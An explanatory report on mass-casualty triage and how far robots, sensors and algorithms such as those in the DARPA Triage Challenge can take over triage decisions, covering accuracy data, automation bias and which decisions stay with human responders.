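# Human control of autonomous triage: responder trust, teamwork and training

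## What triage is and how much of it a machine can be given

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency when there are too few people to treat them all at once. Armies developed it for battle casualties, and civilian ambulance services later adopted it for train crashes, earthquakes and bombings. An ambulance crew ordinarily aims for the best outcome for each patient, but in a mass-casualty incident it aims for the best outcome for the greatest number, as Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues explain in *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008). A medic who spends twenty minutes on a man who will die anyway may lose two people nearby who needed only a tourniquet.

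Most methods use four or five categories, each with a colour. Immediate (red) casualties need treatment now to survive. Delayed (yellow) casualties have serious injuries but can wait, by military estimates for six to eight hours. Minimal (green) casualties would come to little harm without further care, and black marks the dead. The remaining category, expectant, is for living casualties whom responders do not expect to survive with the resources at hand. Who belongs in it depends on the incident, because thirty victims are a different problem with four ambulances than with sixteen. Responders are supposed to return to expectant casualties as help arrives and change their category if they can.

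### One casualty, step by step

Lerner and colleagues sat on a US committee that compared nine triage systems and judged that none had enough evidence behind it to serve as a national standard. The committee built a new system from parts of the nine and called it SALT, for sort, assess, life-saving interventions, and treatment or transport. Suppose a medic uses SALT on a man with a deep thigh wound who is lying on a station platform after an explosion.

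She starts by calling out to the whole crowd that anyone who can walk should go to a marked spot, and then that anyone who needs help should wave. People who do neither come first for individual assessment, because they may be unconscious, followed by those who wave and then those who walked. The man waves, but blood is spreading under his leg. Obvious uncontrolled bleeding puts a casualty in the first group whatever else he can do, so she goes straight to him.

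In SALT triage, a medic performs life-saving interventions before assigning a casualty to a category. These are treatments the casualty needs at once to stay alive: controlling major bleeding, for example by tightening a tourniquet around the thigh; opening the airway; giving a child two rescue breaths; releasing air trapped under pressure in the chest; and injecting an antidote. The medic does these only if she has the training and the supplies within reach.

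Then she works through the questions on the flowchart in Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage*. She first checks whether he is breathing. If he were not, even with his airway open, she would mark him dead. He is, so she checks four more things: whether he obeys commands or moves with purpose, whether he has a pulse in his limbs, whether he is free of respiratory distress, and whether the bleeding is under control. Four yeses would make him delayed, or minimal if he had only minor injuries. He answers her, breathes easily and has stopped bleeding, but she cannot feel a pulse at his wrist. Any no leads to the last question, whether he is likely to survive given current resources. He is immediate if an ambulance is free, but in the same condition he might be expectant if there were forty others on the platform and no transport for hours. The committee foresaw that some first responders would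 find this judgement too hard, and allowed them to tag such casualties immediate until someone with more training arrives.

START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) dates from 1983, and *METASTART* (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2021) calls it the most popular triage system in the world. Anyone who can walk is green. Anyone who does not breathe after one attempt to open the airway is black. Of the rest, a casualty is red if he takes more than 30 breaths a minute, if colour returns slowly to his skin after the medic presses it, or if he cannot follow commands; everyone else is yellow. The committee's description of START has no separate expectant category, so a medic who follows it does not have to consider whether ambulances are available.

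A machine could take over some of these steps far more easily than others. Sensors can observe who is moving and who is breathing. Assigning a category from these observations is close to arithmetic. One of the nine older systems, the Sacco Triage Method, already used a computer algorithm to turn breathing rate, pulse and motor response into a score, and regrouped patients as resources changed. Applying a tourniquet is harder to hand over because it requires hands. A program can compute whether to stop trying to save someone who is still alive so that another person can have the ambulance, but an ambulance service may not want a program to make that decision.

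DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run a competition to build such systems since 2024, and its *Transforming Combat Casualty Care* describes the intended division of labour. First, drones or robots carry sensors over the scene, and algorithms pick out casualties for medics to examine urgently in person. Once medics have treated the most urgent cases, contact sensors on the remaining casualties feed algorithms that predict who will need a life-saving intervention.

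### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage means giving a patient too low a priority, and over-triage means giving one too high a priority. Under-triage harms the patient who is wrongly ranked, such as a woman with internal bleeding who may die waiting for care. Over-triage harms other patients. If a man with a broken wrist is ranked too high, he gets prompt care, but the patient who would have had his place in the ambulance has to wait.

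Everyday trauma care accepts a lot of over-triage to avoid under-triage. Newgard, Fischer and colleagues (2022) give the usual US targets in *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients*. Ambulance crews should take no more than 5% of seriously injured patients to hospitals without a trauma centre, while up to 35% over-triage is tolerable. Actual under-triage ranges from 14% to 34%, and over-triage from 12% to 31%. Reducing one tends to increase the other. *An Educational Video Game in Trauma Triage at Nontrauma Centers* reports a randomised trial using simulated cases, in which one group of physicians under-triaged 22% of severely injured patients and the other 38%. Their over-triage rates were 39% and 34% respectively.

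That tolerance depends on having a spare bed, and after a bombing there may not be one. Researchers dispute how many deaths over-triage causes in that situation. Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong (2007), in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?*, simulated a trauma system under load. In every scenario, the number of critical patients per staffed treatment place affected deaths more than the level of over-triage. Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues replied in a commentary of the same title with a plot of 14 terrorist attacks between 1969 and 2007, in which deaths among the critically injured rose with over-triage. They objected that the simulated casualties arrived in an orderly sequence, which real ones almost never do, and went through a single triage decision, whereas real hospitals make several.

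Fourteen attacks cannot settle whether over-triage causes deaths, because an attack that overwhelms hospitals is likely to produce both hurried sorting and more deaths. But the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Hupert and colleagues replied that deaths also rose with over-triage in their model when the number of non-critical casualties grew. The size of the rise depended on the number of treatment bays, with over-triage doing the most harm where treatment was scarcest.

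### How accurately trained people triage

Franc and colleagues pooled studies of START, most of them simulations. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* (Carenzo, Gamberini and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 full-scale exercises with actors as casualties. In *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance* (Kman, Way and colleagues, 2025), 282 ambulance clinicians and medical trainees responded to a virtual subway bombing. The newest figures come from *The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a British field test where police, firefighters and ambulance staff sorted 37 simulated casualties. Real incidents rarely leave good records, but Lerner and colleagues cite one exception, the train crash in the table.

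| Source | Method and setting | Correct | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerner and colleagues | START, real train crash, 2002 | 48% | 49% | 2% |
| Franc and colleagues | START, pooled studies | 73% | 14% | 10% |
| Carenzo and colleagues | START, full-scale exercises | 83.6% | 12.6% | 3.7% |
| Kman and colleagues | SALT, virtual reality | 75.8% | 10% | 8.7% |
| Park and colleagues | Ten Second Triage, field exercise | 80.3% | 13.1% | 6.2% |

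Trained people triage roughly three in four casualties correctly in exercises, sometimes a little better. They do best at the extremes of severity. In the pooled START studies, responders correctly sorted 87% of green casualties and 66% of yellow ones. In the virtual bombing, they recognised the dead patient 96% of the time and the delayed patients half the time. Many also misapplied the expectant tag.

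These numbers probably overstate real performance. *Accuracy of triage systems for mass casualty incidents in live simulations* (Marcussen et al., 2023) reviewed 15 live exercises and found a risk of bias in all of them. Actors cannot fake a racing pulse, so organisers supply the vital signs and responders do not have to measure them. No exercise reproduces the pressure of a real disaster. The train crash also suggests that real performance is worse, but the comparison is imperfect. Researchers there compared tags with how patients eventually fared, whereas exercises usually compare them with an answer fixed in advance, and there is no agreed standard for what counts as correct.

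The denominators also differ. In the table, under-triage is a share of all casualties, while the trauma-system figures of 14% to 34% are shares of the seriously injured. If 20 people in 100 are badly hurt and responders miss five of them, under-triage is 5% by the first measure and 25% by the second. Machine and human error rates can be compared directly only if both use the same measure.

### Where triage happens

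Primary triage is the first sorting at the scene. Responders have seconds for each casualty and rely mostly on what they can see, hear and feel. Taking a blood pressure is too slow, and nobody can judge skin colour in the dark. In the British exercise, ten ambulance responders with the standard physiological tool took 1,500 seconds to sort everyone, and the last casualty in need of a life-saving intervention waited 1,377 seconds for it. Teams of ten with the Ten Second tool finished in 300 to 480 seconds, and the longest wait fell to between 185 and 416 seconds. Only one run tested the standard tool alone, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The "ten seconds" is the pace of a whole team. With ten people working at once, each casualty took roughly 80 to 130 seconds of responder time, and a lone responder would have needed most of an hour or longer to sort everyone.

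Secondary triage repeats the sorting on the way to hospital and on arrival, with more staff, more equipment and somewhat more time. Doctors receiving victims of the 2016 attack in Nice took 147 seconds per patient on average, according to *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* (2026), which also reports 75.4% accuracy for a two-stage hospital process in an exercise. Repeating the sorting can make up for errors in individual decisions. In the computer model of *Triage and trauma workload in mass casualty*, a series of decisions at 80% accuracy let trauma teams cope about as long as one perfect decision would have. However, some patients miss the first sorting. Walking casualties often leave the scene and reach the nearest hospital before anyone has assessed them, and *Mass Casualty Trauma Triage*, a guide for ambulance services, warns that orderly tagging and transport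 may not be feasible while an attacker is still a threat.

Hospitals miss less obvious injuries even on ordinary days. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* records that in 2023, 24% of severely injured patients arrived without a trauma team to meet them. Thirty-eight of those patients died, 37 of them after a low-energy fall.

Emergency dispatch happens before any responder has seen the patient. The call-taker relies on what a caller, often a frightened relative, says over the phone, and must decide quickly what to send while other calls wait. Whether the choice was right becomes clear later. *Assessing the appropriateness of helicopter emergency medical services for non-traumatic emergencies*, a study from rural Japan, uses the final diagnosis as a guide. It counts a helicopter request as over-triage if the patient turned out not to need one, and a ground ambulance as under-triage if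 the patient turned out to need a helicopter.

In the emergency department, a triage nurse usually sees one patient at a time, with measured vital signs and perhaps a medical record. Triage took 2.4 minutes on average in the department described in *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*. Even with this extra time and information, nurses still make errors. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals and estimated that nurses mistriaged about a third; the nurses recognised 66% of critically ill patients. A nurse who doubts a machine's advice can look at the patient again, but a medic with thirty casualties often cannot, so results from emergency departments may not apply to disaster scenes.

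### Who decides, and who only seems to

Discussions of automation place the person in, on or off the "loop", meaning the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision. For example, software on a drone proposes "immediate" priority for a woman behind a collapsed wall, but her priority does not change until a medic confirms the proposal. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can step in. The software reorders the evacuation list as the drone flies, and ambulance crews follow the list, but a medical commander can move a name. With the human off the loop, the software ranks the casualties and sends a driverless vehicle to the first of them, and nobody reviews the ranking. These labels describe only the formal arrangement, so a medic who confirms thirty proposals a minute without checking them still counts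 as in the loop.

The same program can be used for decision support, where it advises and a person decides, or for delegation, where it decides in the person's place. A nurse who reads the program's suggested priority, looks at the patient and enters her own priority is using decision support. If a hospital lets the suggestion stand unless someone objects, it has delegated the decision, with a human on the loop.

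Trust also differs from reliance. Trust is a person's attitude that the machine will serve their goals when they cannot be sure that it will, while reliance is what the person does with its advice. A paramedic may say he distrusts the program but follow it all night because he has no time to examine anyone, while a colleague who trusts it checks every pulse because her service requires it. A questionnaire about trust would therefore be a poor guide to what either of them does. Appropriate reliance means following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so responders need some way to tell whether it is right.

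Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A medic makes the first kind of error by leaving a man with internal bleeding until last because the screen shows him as minimal. The second kind is an error of omission and may leave no trace in the record. It occurs, for example, when a drone fails to detect a casualty at the end of a corridor and the medic does not look there because the screen shows nobody.

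A triage machine is most useful when there are too few responders for the number of casualties, but that is also when responders have the least time to examine patients and catch the machine's mistakes.

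## How a triage machine assesses casualties and what it tells the medic

The robots in the DARPA Triage Challenge look for much the same signs as a medic doing primary triage, but without touching anyone. The University of Pennsylvania's entry consists of a drone, several wheeled robots and a base station. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works and which parts failed. For example, it might have to assess a woman lying in a field at night after an aircraft crash, awake but bleeding from an abdominal wound.

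### From the drone to the medic's screen

The drone flies over first. At night it uses a thermal camera, and a program trained to recognise people finds the casualty in the image. The software calculates the person's location from the drone's GPS position and the angle of the camera. Because the drone passes over the same person several times, the software treats any detection within two metres of an earlier one as the same casualty. It gives any detection farther away a new casualty number.

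A robot then drives to her. A loudspeaker asks her to keep still, an operator signals that the robot is in the right place, and the sensors record for ten to fifteen seconds. A thermal camera measures her breathing from the change in temperature around her nostrils when she exhales. In the team's trials, the camera's measurements agreed with those from a chest strap about 90% of the time, as long as the surroundings were at least 5°F (about 3°C) warmer or cooler than the person's face and breath. If the camera cannot see her face, the system uses radar to detect her chest movements instead. Radar also measures her heart rate, but the signal can disappear if she moves.

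The team had first tried to read the pulse from video, since skin changes colour slightly with each heartbeat. One method took about 45 seconds and often failed when the robot had no clear view of skin. A neural network seemed to do better, and the team used it in the 2024 competition. Further analysis suggested that it tended to report 72 to 78 beats per minute whatever the true rate was. If the woman's heart were racing from loss of blood, the medic would see a normal pulse on the screen and have no reason to doubt it.

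To check alertness, the robot records the casualty's spoken answers and speech-recognition software transcribes them. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) then judges whether the answers are coherent. The same model answers short questions about two photographs of the casualty, such as whether there is trauma to the torso. The system reports an injury if the answer is yes for either photograph, which makes it less likely to miss a wound but more likely to raise a false alarm.

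Hughes and colleagues compared three ways of reading the photographs and used the best one for each finding. Accuracy was 83.5% for head wounds, 80.6% for whether the eyes were open and 74.6% for torso wounds, but only 50.5% for severe bleeding, which is about the same as random guessing.

The robot sends its report when the radio link is strong enough, through another robot if necessary. The medic sees the woman as an icon on a map in the Android Team Awareness Kit, an app that soldiers and first responders already use. The icon's colour shows how urgent her case is, and tapping it opens the full report with a photograph. The system also produces a short description of her and her surroundings so that the medic can find her.

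DARPA's *Systems Competition* lists what the robots had to report in 2025: location, severe bleeding, respiratory distress, heart and breathing rates, wounds in four regions of the body, and the responses of the eyes, voice and limbs. Teams earned no points for assigning a triage category, so their scores measure how well the machines observe casualties, not how well they rank them. The scoring also encouraged teams to answer when the evidence was weak. A correct answer on severe bleeding earned four points and a wrong one lost two. If a blank earns nothing, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one in three. The form offered "not testable" as an answer for wounds and alertness, but not for bleeding. A medic might prefer a blank to an unreliable answer, because it shows that she still has to check the casualty herself.

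### Filling the gaps with a Bayesian network

Triage machines often leave findings blank. The robots of Carnegie Mellon University's Team Chiron, which competed in 2024, had to report nine findings for each of 20 casualties, but their detectors produced an answer for only 55 of the 180. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes the program the team built to infer the missing findings.

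A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from "head wound" to "eyes closed" means that the first affects the probability of the second. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depends only on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete set of findings:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

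Programmers usually estimate such tables from data, but no public dataset of mass-casualty incidents exists, so the team interviewed three experts in emergency medicine, each with more than ten years of experience, and turned their rules into numbers. The team gave strong links, such as a leg amputation causing severe bleeding, a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, and moderate links 0.4 to 0.6. The experts then reviewed the draft, and the engineers adjusted it by hand.

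One entry in the tables is a probability of 0.7 that a casualty with a head wound has closed eyes. Two more numbers are needed to work an example, and these are invented: 20% of casualties have a head wound, and 10% of those without one have closed eyes. Of 100 casualties, 20 have head wounds and 14 of them have closed eyes. Of the other 80, 8 have closed eyes. When a camera reports closed eyes, the probability of a head wound therefore rises from 20% to 64%:

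P(wound | closed) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64

If smoke hides the casualty's face, the network leaves the eyes out of the calculation. The probability stays at 20% unless another finding, such as slurred speech, changes it. The network can therefore produce an answer for every variable, however little the sensors have detected.

The calculation treats the camera's report as certain. If the eye detector were right only 80% of the time, it would report closed eyes for about 33 of the 100 casualties. About 12 of those would have head wounds, and the correct probability would be 37%. Team Chiron's network could not make this correction because the detectors supplied labels without any measure of confidence. In a companion paper, *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026) warn that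 small errors in one detector could cause large ones in the final output, although they did not observe this in their tests.

| Findings, out of 180 | Detectors alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 96 |
| Wrong | 30 | 75 |
| No answer | 125 | 9 |

The network nearly quadrupled the number of correct findings. The detectors had reported nothing about head wounds, but the network got 15 of 20 right. It also got 12 of 20 right for severe bleeding. However, it raised the number of wrong findings from 30 to 75, and a medic is less likely to recheck a wrong finding than a blank. The nine remaining blanks are for a casualty the robots never located.

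The team's points rose from 25 to 61 out of 132 in one scenario and from 16 to 45 out of 108 in the other. In 2024, however, wrong answers lost no points, so filling in a blank could never lower the score. Rusiecki and colleagues also found that the network did better on every finding than random choice among the permitted answers, but always giving the most common answer would have been a harder standard to beat. The evidence comes from one team's robots in two scenarios, after a hardware failure ruled out a third.

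### Predicting who will need treatment

The robots report a casualty's condition when they find her, while algorithms in the challenge's data competition predict which patients will later receive a life-saving intervention. DARPA's *Data Competition* divides the interventions into six groups, from tourniquets to brain surgery. The records come from real trauma patients in two hospital systems and begin in the ambulance or helicopter.

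For the 2025 test, DARPA (2025) used 1,273 cases the teams had not seen. An algorithm received each patient's data in short segments and, after each segment, gave a probability for every group of interventions. A prediction counted only if it came at least five minutes before the treatment. The correct answer was the treatment the patient received, so a patient who needed blood but did not get any counted as not needing it.

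According to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*, Coordinated Robotics won in 2024 with 625 points and MSAI came second with 555. In 2025 MSAI won with 77.39 out of 100 and Coordinated Robotics came second with 75.86. The two years' scores are not comparable because DARPA changed the scoring and the data after 2024. An algorithm that always answered "no" would have scored 50 under the 2025 formula. Two of the nine teams scored exactly 50 and two scored less, including CAMA, which had come third in 2024.

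Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is easier to interpret. Sensitivity is the share of patients needing an intervention whom the algorithm flags, and specificity is the share of the other patients whom it leaves unflagged. An algorithm that flags nobody has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however rare the intervention is. Pamplin, who manages the programme for DARPA, reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge* how many of the nine teams passed 70% and 80% with three sets of data: vital signs, basic records and expanded records. Basic records add details such as age, injury and level of consciousness to the vital signs, and expanded records add laboratory tests, procedures and medications.

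| Teams above 70% / above 80% | Vital signs only | Basic records | Expanded records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood products | 5 / 0 | 4 / 1 | 4 / 1 |
| Airway and breathing | 5 / 0 | 5 / 1 | 4 / 1 |
| Neurological treatment | 5 / 2 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 3 |
| Damage-control procedures | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 2 |
| Chest decompression | 2 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 1 |
| Bleeding control | 3 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 1 |

Fuller records mostly helped algorithms that were already good. In total, teams exceeded 70% 24 times with vital signs only and 23 times with expanded records, but they exceeded 80% twice with vital signs and nine times with expanded records. MSAI's own score hardly changed, at 25.53 with vital signs and 25.87 with all the data, out of a possible 33.3. That is encouraging for medics in the field, who have a monitor but no laboratory results. However, under DARPA's rules, the "vital signs only" data also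 included information about interventions. A record of a tourniquet, for example, is a strong hint that the patient may need blood.

Published models often look better than this. The review *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* cites bleeding models with an area under the curve above 0.9, meaning that a randomly chosen bleeding patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who is not bleeding more than 90% of the time. Researchers had not tested most of those models on patients from elsewhere.

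DARPA's *Data Competition Rules* (2026) add a task closer to triage, in which algorithms distribute medical resources among several casualties in a simulated incident. As in 2025, the rules forbid human input, so the competition measures only the algorithm's performance. A medic using the algorithm could do better or worse than the algorithm alone.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a scene has 40 casualties and 8 need a life-saving intervention. An algorithm with 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity, which would have been among the better results in 2025, finds 6 of the 8 and misses 2. It also wrongly flags a quarter of the other 32, or 8 people. The medic sees 14 flags, of which 6 are correct.

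The flags still help the medic decide whom to examine first. If she starts with the 14 flagged casualties, she reaches 6 of the 8 who need an intervention, whereas 14 casualties chosen at random would include about 3. If she stops there, she misses the two who are among the 26 unflagged casualties, and nothing on the screen distinguishes them from the other 24.

Balanced accuracy does not show how the errors divide between misses and false alarms. An algorithm with a lower threshold for raising a flag might find 7 of the 8 and raise 12 false alarms, while one with a higher threshold might find 5 and raise 4. All three versions have a balanced accuracy of 75%, but the low-threshold version under-triages one person and the high-threshold version under-triages three. Which version is best depends on how many people are free to check the flags.

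False alarms also make up a larger share of flags as the intervention becomes rarer. The weights in DARPA's 2025 rules imply that about 8 in every 100 data segments came before a transfusion. An algorithm with 75% sensitivity and specificity would flag 6 of those 8 segments and 23 of the other 92, so only about one flag in five would be right.

### A bleeding-risk app and tests of language models

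APPRAISE-HRI, an Android app that the US Army has taken through regulatory review, estimates a casualty's risk of serious bleeding from heart rate and blood pressure. Lagasse (2024), in *FDA clears first AI software for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties*, calls it the first triage system that the US medical regulator has cleared for this purpose. A monitor attached to the casualty sends readings to the app, which updates its estimate every minute and displays it as level I, II or III. According to the clearance summary that Innolitics publishes, the app is not intended to diagnose or direct treatment, so in law it is decision support.

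According to the Defense Health Agency's *APPRAISE Lands Publication in New England's Top Medical Journal* (2025), the developers trained the software on 1,700 cases and validated it on nearly 6,000. About 9% of the validation patients had bleeding injuries. These patients were 6.88 times as likely as the others to be at level III, and 0.18 times as likely to be at level I. These figures imply that roughly 41% of level III patients and 2% of level I patients had a bleeding injury. A low reading is therefore more informative than a high one, at least among patients like these, who were in emergency departments or on their way to hospital. The agency describes training for medics but gives no results from use in the field.

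Experienced clinicians also find bleeding hard to judge. *Identification of major hemorrhage in trauma patients in the prehospital setting* reports that they missed major bleeding or misdiagnosed it in about one patient in ten. Patients whose bleeding they missed died at three times the overall rate in the study. Clinicians were more likely to miss bleeding in patients with penetrating or abdominal wounds, so the woman in the field is a difficult case for a person as well as a robot.

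Researchers have tested language models mainly on the kind of triage used in emergency departments. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compares two tools that question patients directly. The tool that assigned urgency with a language model chose the correct level more often, and under-triaged less, than the tool that used a statistical model and structured questions. But the first tool also ran on a newer language model, GPT-5.2, while the second used GPT-4o for most of its text, so the cause of the difference is unclear from this comparison.

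*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) examines a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, after further training on triage. Small models suit hospitals that want to keep patient records on their own computers, and would also suit a robot without an internet connection. The standard they have to meet may be low, since the paper cites an international assessment that found triage accuracy of 44% to 50% in some settings.

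*Syn-STARTS* (2025) presents a method for generating artificial START cases to test language models on disaster triage. These written cases supply the observations that START requires, which a machine at a real scene would first have to obtain. The Penn robots' trouble with severe bleeding is a better indication of how hard that is than any score on written cases.

### What can go wrong at the scene

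In the 2025 competition, robots had to work through smoke, dust and darkness, and some casualties lay under a shallow layer of rubble. DART, the winning team, scored 536 points on the aircraft-crash course and 192 in the night ambush. Darkness may not fully explain the lower score, because the courses differed in other ways and another team, UAS-DTU, did much better at night. DARPA planned to hide some casualties completely in the 2026 finals, which a University of Maryland team won, according to *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026).

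A casualty can also be missing from the map after the drone has seen her. The Penn system's two-metre rule could merge two people lying side by side into one icon, or show a man who crawls three metres as two casualties. DARPA's 2025 courses included casualties with overlapping limbs. A medic who finds one person at an icon still has to check for another beside them.

Reports also go out of date. Some casualties in 2025 got worse during the run, and DARPA gave extra points to teams that reassessed them, though it did not expect teams to do so. The woman with the abdominal wound might answer clearly when the robot reaches her and be unconscious ten minutes later. Her icon would not change unless a robot returned or a medic updated it, and a weak radio link could delay the new report. Wearable sensors could track her continuously, and *ATRACT* (2026), a battlefield design with a human in the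 loop, combines them with drones. But Rusiecki and colleagues point out that the casualty must already be wearing the device, which is unrealistic for most civilians.

Skin tone may affect any method that reads the pulse from video, because darker skin absorbs more of the light that carries the signal. The Penn team's video method also had to identify skin by its colour before measuring anything. Pamplin shows heart-rate predictions for simulated patients with different skin tones, but neither he nor Hughes and colleagues report accuracy by skin tone for real people. Until someone measures this, a medic cannot know whether a camera's pulse readings are equally reliable for all her patients. If she has time, she can check a reading by feeling the pulse at the patient's wrist.

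## Which decisions stay with the responder, and the safeguards that keep them there

An ambulance service can automate one part of triage without automating the next. Such a job is usually divided into the four stages in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000): gathering information, interpreting it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A robot gathers information about the woman with the abdominal wound when it measures her breathing, and software interprets it by inferring that she is probably bleeding. Someone then has to choose her place in the queue, and a stretcher crew acts on the choice.

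Gathering information can be almost fully autonomous. A drone does not need permission for each turn of a search, because a wasted pass takes a few minutes and can be repeated. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo also leaves searching and mapping to the machines and rescue priorities to people. But a person should decide when the search is finished. Longo warns that only people visible to the system may come to be considered eligible for rescue, which would leave out those indoors or under debris. The sensors can also be unreliable. One drone method for measuring heart rate that Longo cites had an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute and failed in a third of recordings.

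Software can also interpret findings without approval, as long as the medic can see the findings and correct the result. Declaring death is an exception. The Aerial Remote Triage System, another of Longo's examples, has a violet category for cases where it would be unethical to declare death from a distance. Responders who see a violet tag on the map know that somebody still has to go and check.

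Choosing whom to treat first is harder to hand over to a machine, because it determines who waits. The machine can propose a category and raise someone's priority on its own, since a mistake usually means a wasted visit. Lowering someone's priority should require a medic's approval.

For the last stage, acting, the main consideration is whether anyone can undo the action in time. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* reports a proposal to assign authority by clinical risk and reversibility, which would let machines do tasks such as drafting documents. At a disaster, software could send a robot back for a second look without asking, but it should not send away the only ambulance, which may be half an hour from returning when someone notices the mistake.

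### An experiment on who should choose

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of sharing triage decisions between a person and a software agent. In February 2021 they asked 21 people with no medical background to play a hospital physician during a pandemic. Each participant sorted four series of 16 patients into intensive care, an ordinary ward or treatment at home, with three intensive-care beds and six ward beds available. Participants sorted the first series alone. In the other three, which came in random order, they received advice from the agent, divided the patients with it, or gave it instructions and let it sort everyone.

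A medical expert had judged beforehand which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines. Compliance was highest when participants divided the patients with the agent, and next highest when they received its advice. When the agent sorted everyone, compliance was not significantly better than when people worked alone. More simulated patients also survived when participants divided the patients with the agent or received its advice than in the other two arrangements.

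The experiment favours shared decisions, but this may be partly because the agent was weak. Many participants put a severely ill but fit patient on the ward to keep an intensive-care bed free in case a sicker patient arrived. The agent could not adapt to such changes of goal, though a better one might have. Participants' sense of control did not differ significantly between the arrangements, even though their actual influence did, so an ambulance service cannot find out whether its medics are in control by asking them.

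### The expectant category and the withdrawal of care

Placing a living casualty in the expectant category combines a medical prediction with a decision about resources. Software may predict survival well but have no data showing that two more ambulances are ten minutes away. Wrong predictions can also go unnoticed. If a medic leaves a man untreated because the program predicted he had no chance, the man will probably die, and the prediction will look correct even if treatment would have saved him. A program trained on such records would then predict death for similar patients.

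Withdrawing care is harder still, because the patient is already using the ventilator or the surgeon's time that someone else needs. Hospitals may give this decision to a triage team. *Patient information items needed to guide the allocation of scarce life-sustaining resources* describes an effort to agree on the information such a team should see to judge a patient's prognosis, while excluding details that might introduce bias. A machine could help by assembling only that information.

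One argument for delegating more than this is that it could ease the moral burden on responders. Umlauf, Remley and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments to Save Lives*, expect a large war to force medics to make complex triage decisions repeatedly. They hope decision support can reduce moral injury, the lasting guilt or shame that such decisions can cause. Van den Bosch and colleagues' participants reported a lighter moral burden when the agent decided, but they also liked the task less, and several said they felt less involved. Longo doubts that distance protects people, since an operator may watch a casualty up close on a screen without being able to help.

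Software can reasonably estimate survival, count supplies and alert the medic when an expectant casualty might now be treatable. A person who knows what help is coming should decide whether to class anyone as expectant or withdraw treatment. That person needs a policy to apply, and the US military appears to want a better one. In *Enhancing Mass Casualty Response in the US Department of Defense*, a panel of 46 people strongly supported writing guidelines for the care of expectant casualties.

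### What the Army's experts asked for

In *Automated Clinical Decision Support for Triage and Monitoring of Military Casualties*, Williams, Caldwell and colleagues asked 12 specialists what an automated triage aid should take into account. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer repeated surveys and can revise their views between rounds. Theirs had three rounds, each followed by an online meeting. The panel had nine physicians, two nurses and one medic or paramedic, and eight of them had taken part in mass-casualty triage.

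| Possible input | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Heart rate | 91% |
| Blood oxygen | 91% |
| Time since a tourniquet went on | 73% |
| Blood pressure | 64% |
| Breathing rate | 64% |
| Shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) | 33% |
| Glasgow Coma Scale | 27% |
| Resources each type of injury requires | 18% |
| Time since injury | 18% |

The panel mostly wanted a few direct measurements. None of the ready-made warning scores passed 50% support, and the study counted anything below 50% as no consensus. The panel also said some checks should remain manual, such as shaking a casualty and shouting to see whether he responds. This may explain the low support for using the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for consciousness, as an input.

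The low figure for resources matters more, because a system built from the agreed inputs could rank casualties by how ill they are but could not identify who is expectant without data on resources. The panel was also small and included at most one person whose main job is field care.

A larger panel made a similar distinction. Franc, Verde and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of artificial intelligence-guided clinical decision support in disaster medicine*, recruited 131 disaster specialists from 38 countries, although only 63 completed the final round. The panel rated the importance of 47 possible uses of AI from one to seven and reached consensus on five, all in planning and logistics, such as routing transport and distributing patients within a hospital. Help with ethical dilemmas was among the five lowest-rated uses, which scored between 3.1 and 4.3. Sorting mass-casualty victims scored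 well on average, but the experts disagreed too much for consensus. Because the ratings measured importance, a low score could mean that an expert thought a use was wrong or only that it would not help much.

### Confirmation, and what happens when nobody answers

The most obvious safeguard is to have a medic confirm every tag, so that a false reading can't lower a casualty's priority before anyone has checked the reading. This takes the medic's time.

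Suppose drones report 54 casualties and one medic needs 20 seconds to review the proposal for each. Reviewing them all will take her 18 minutes. At the pace of the British field exercise, she could have sorted between 8 and 13 people in person in that time. If she has only five minutes for reviews, she can review 15 proposals properly or spend less than six seconds on each of the 54.

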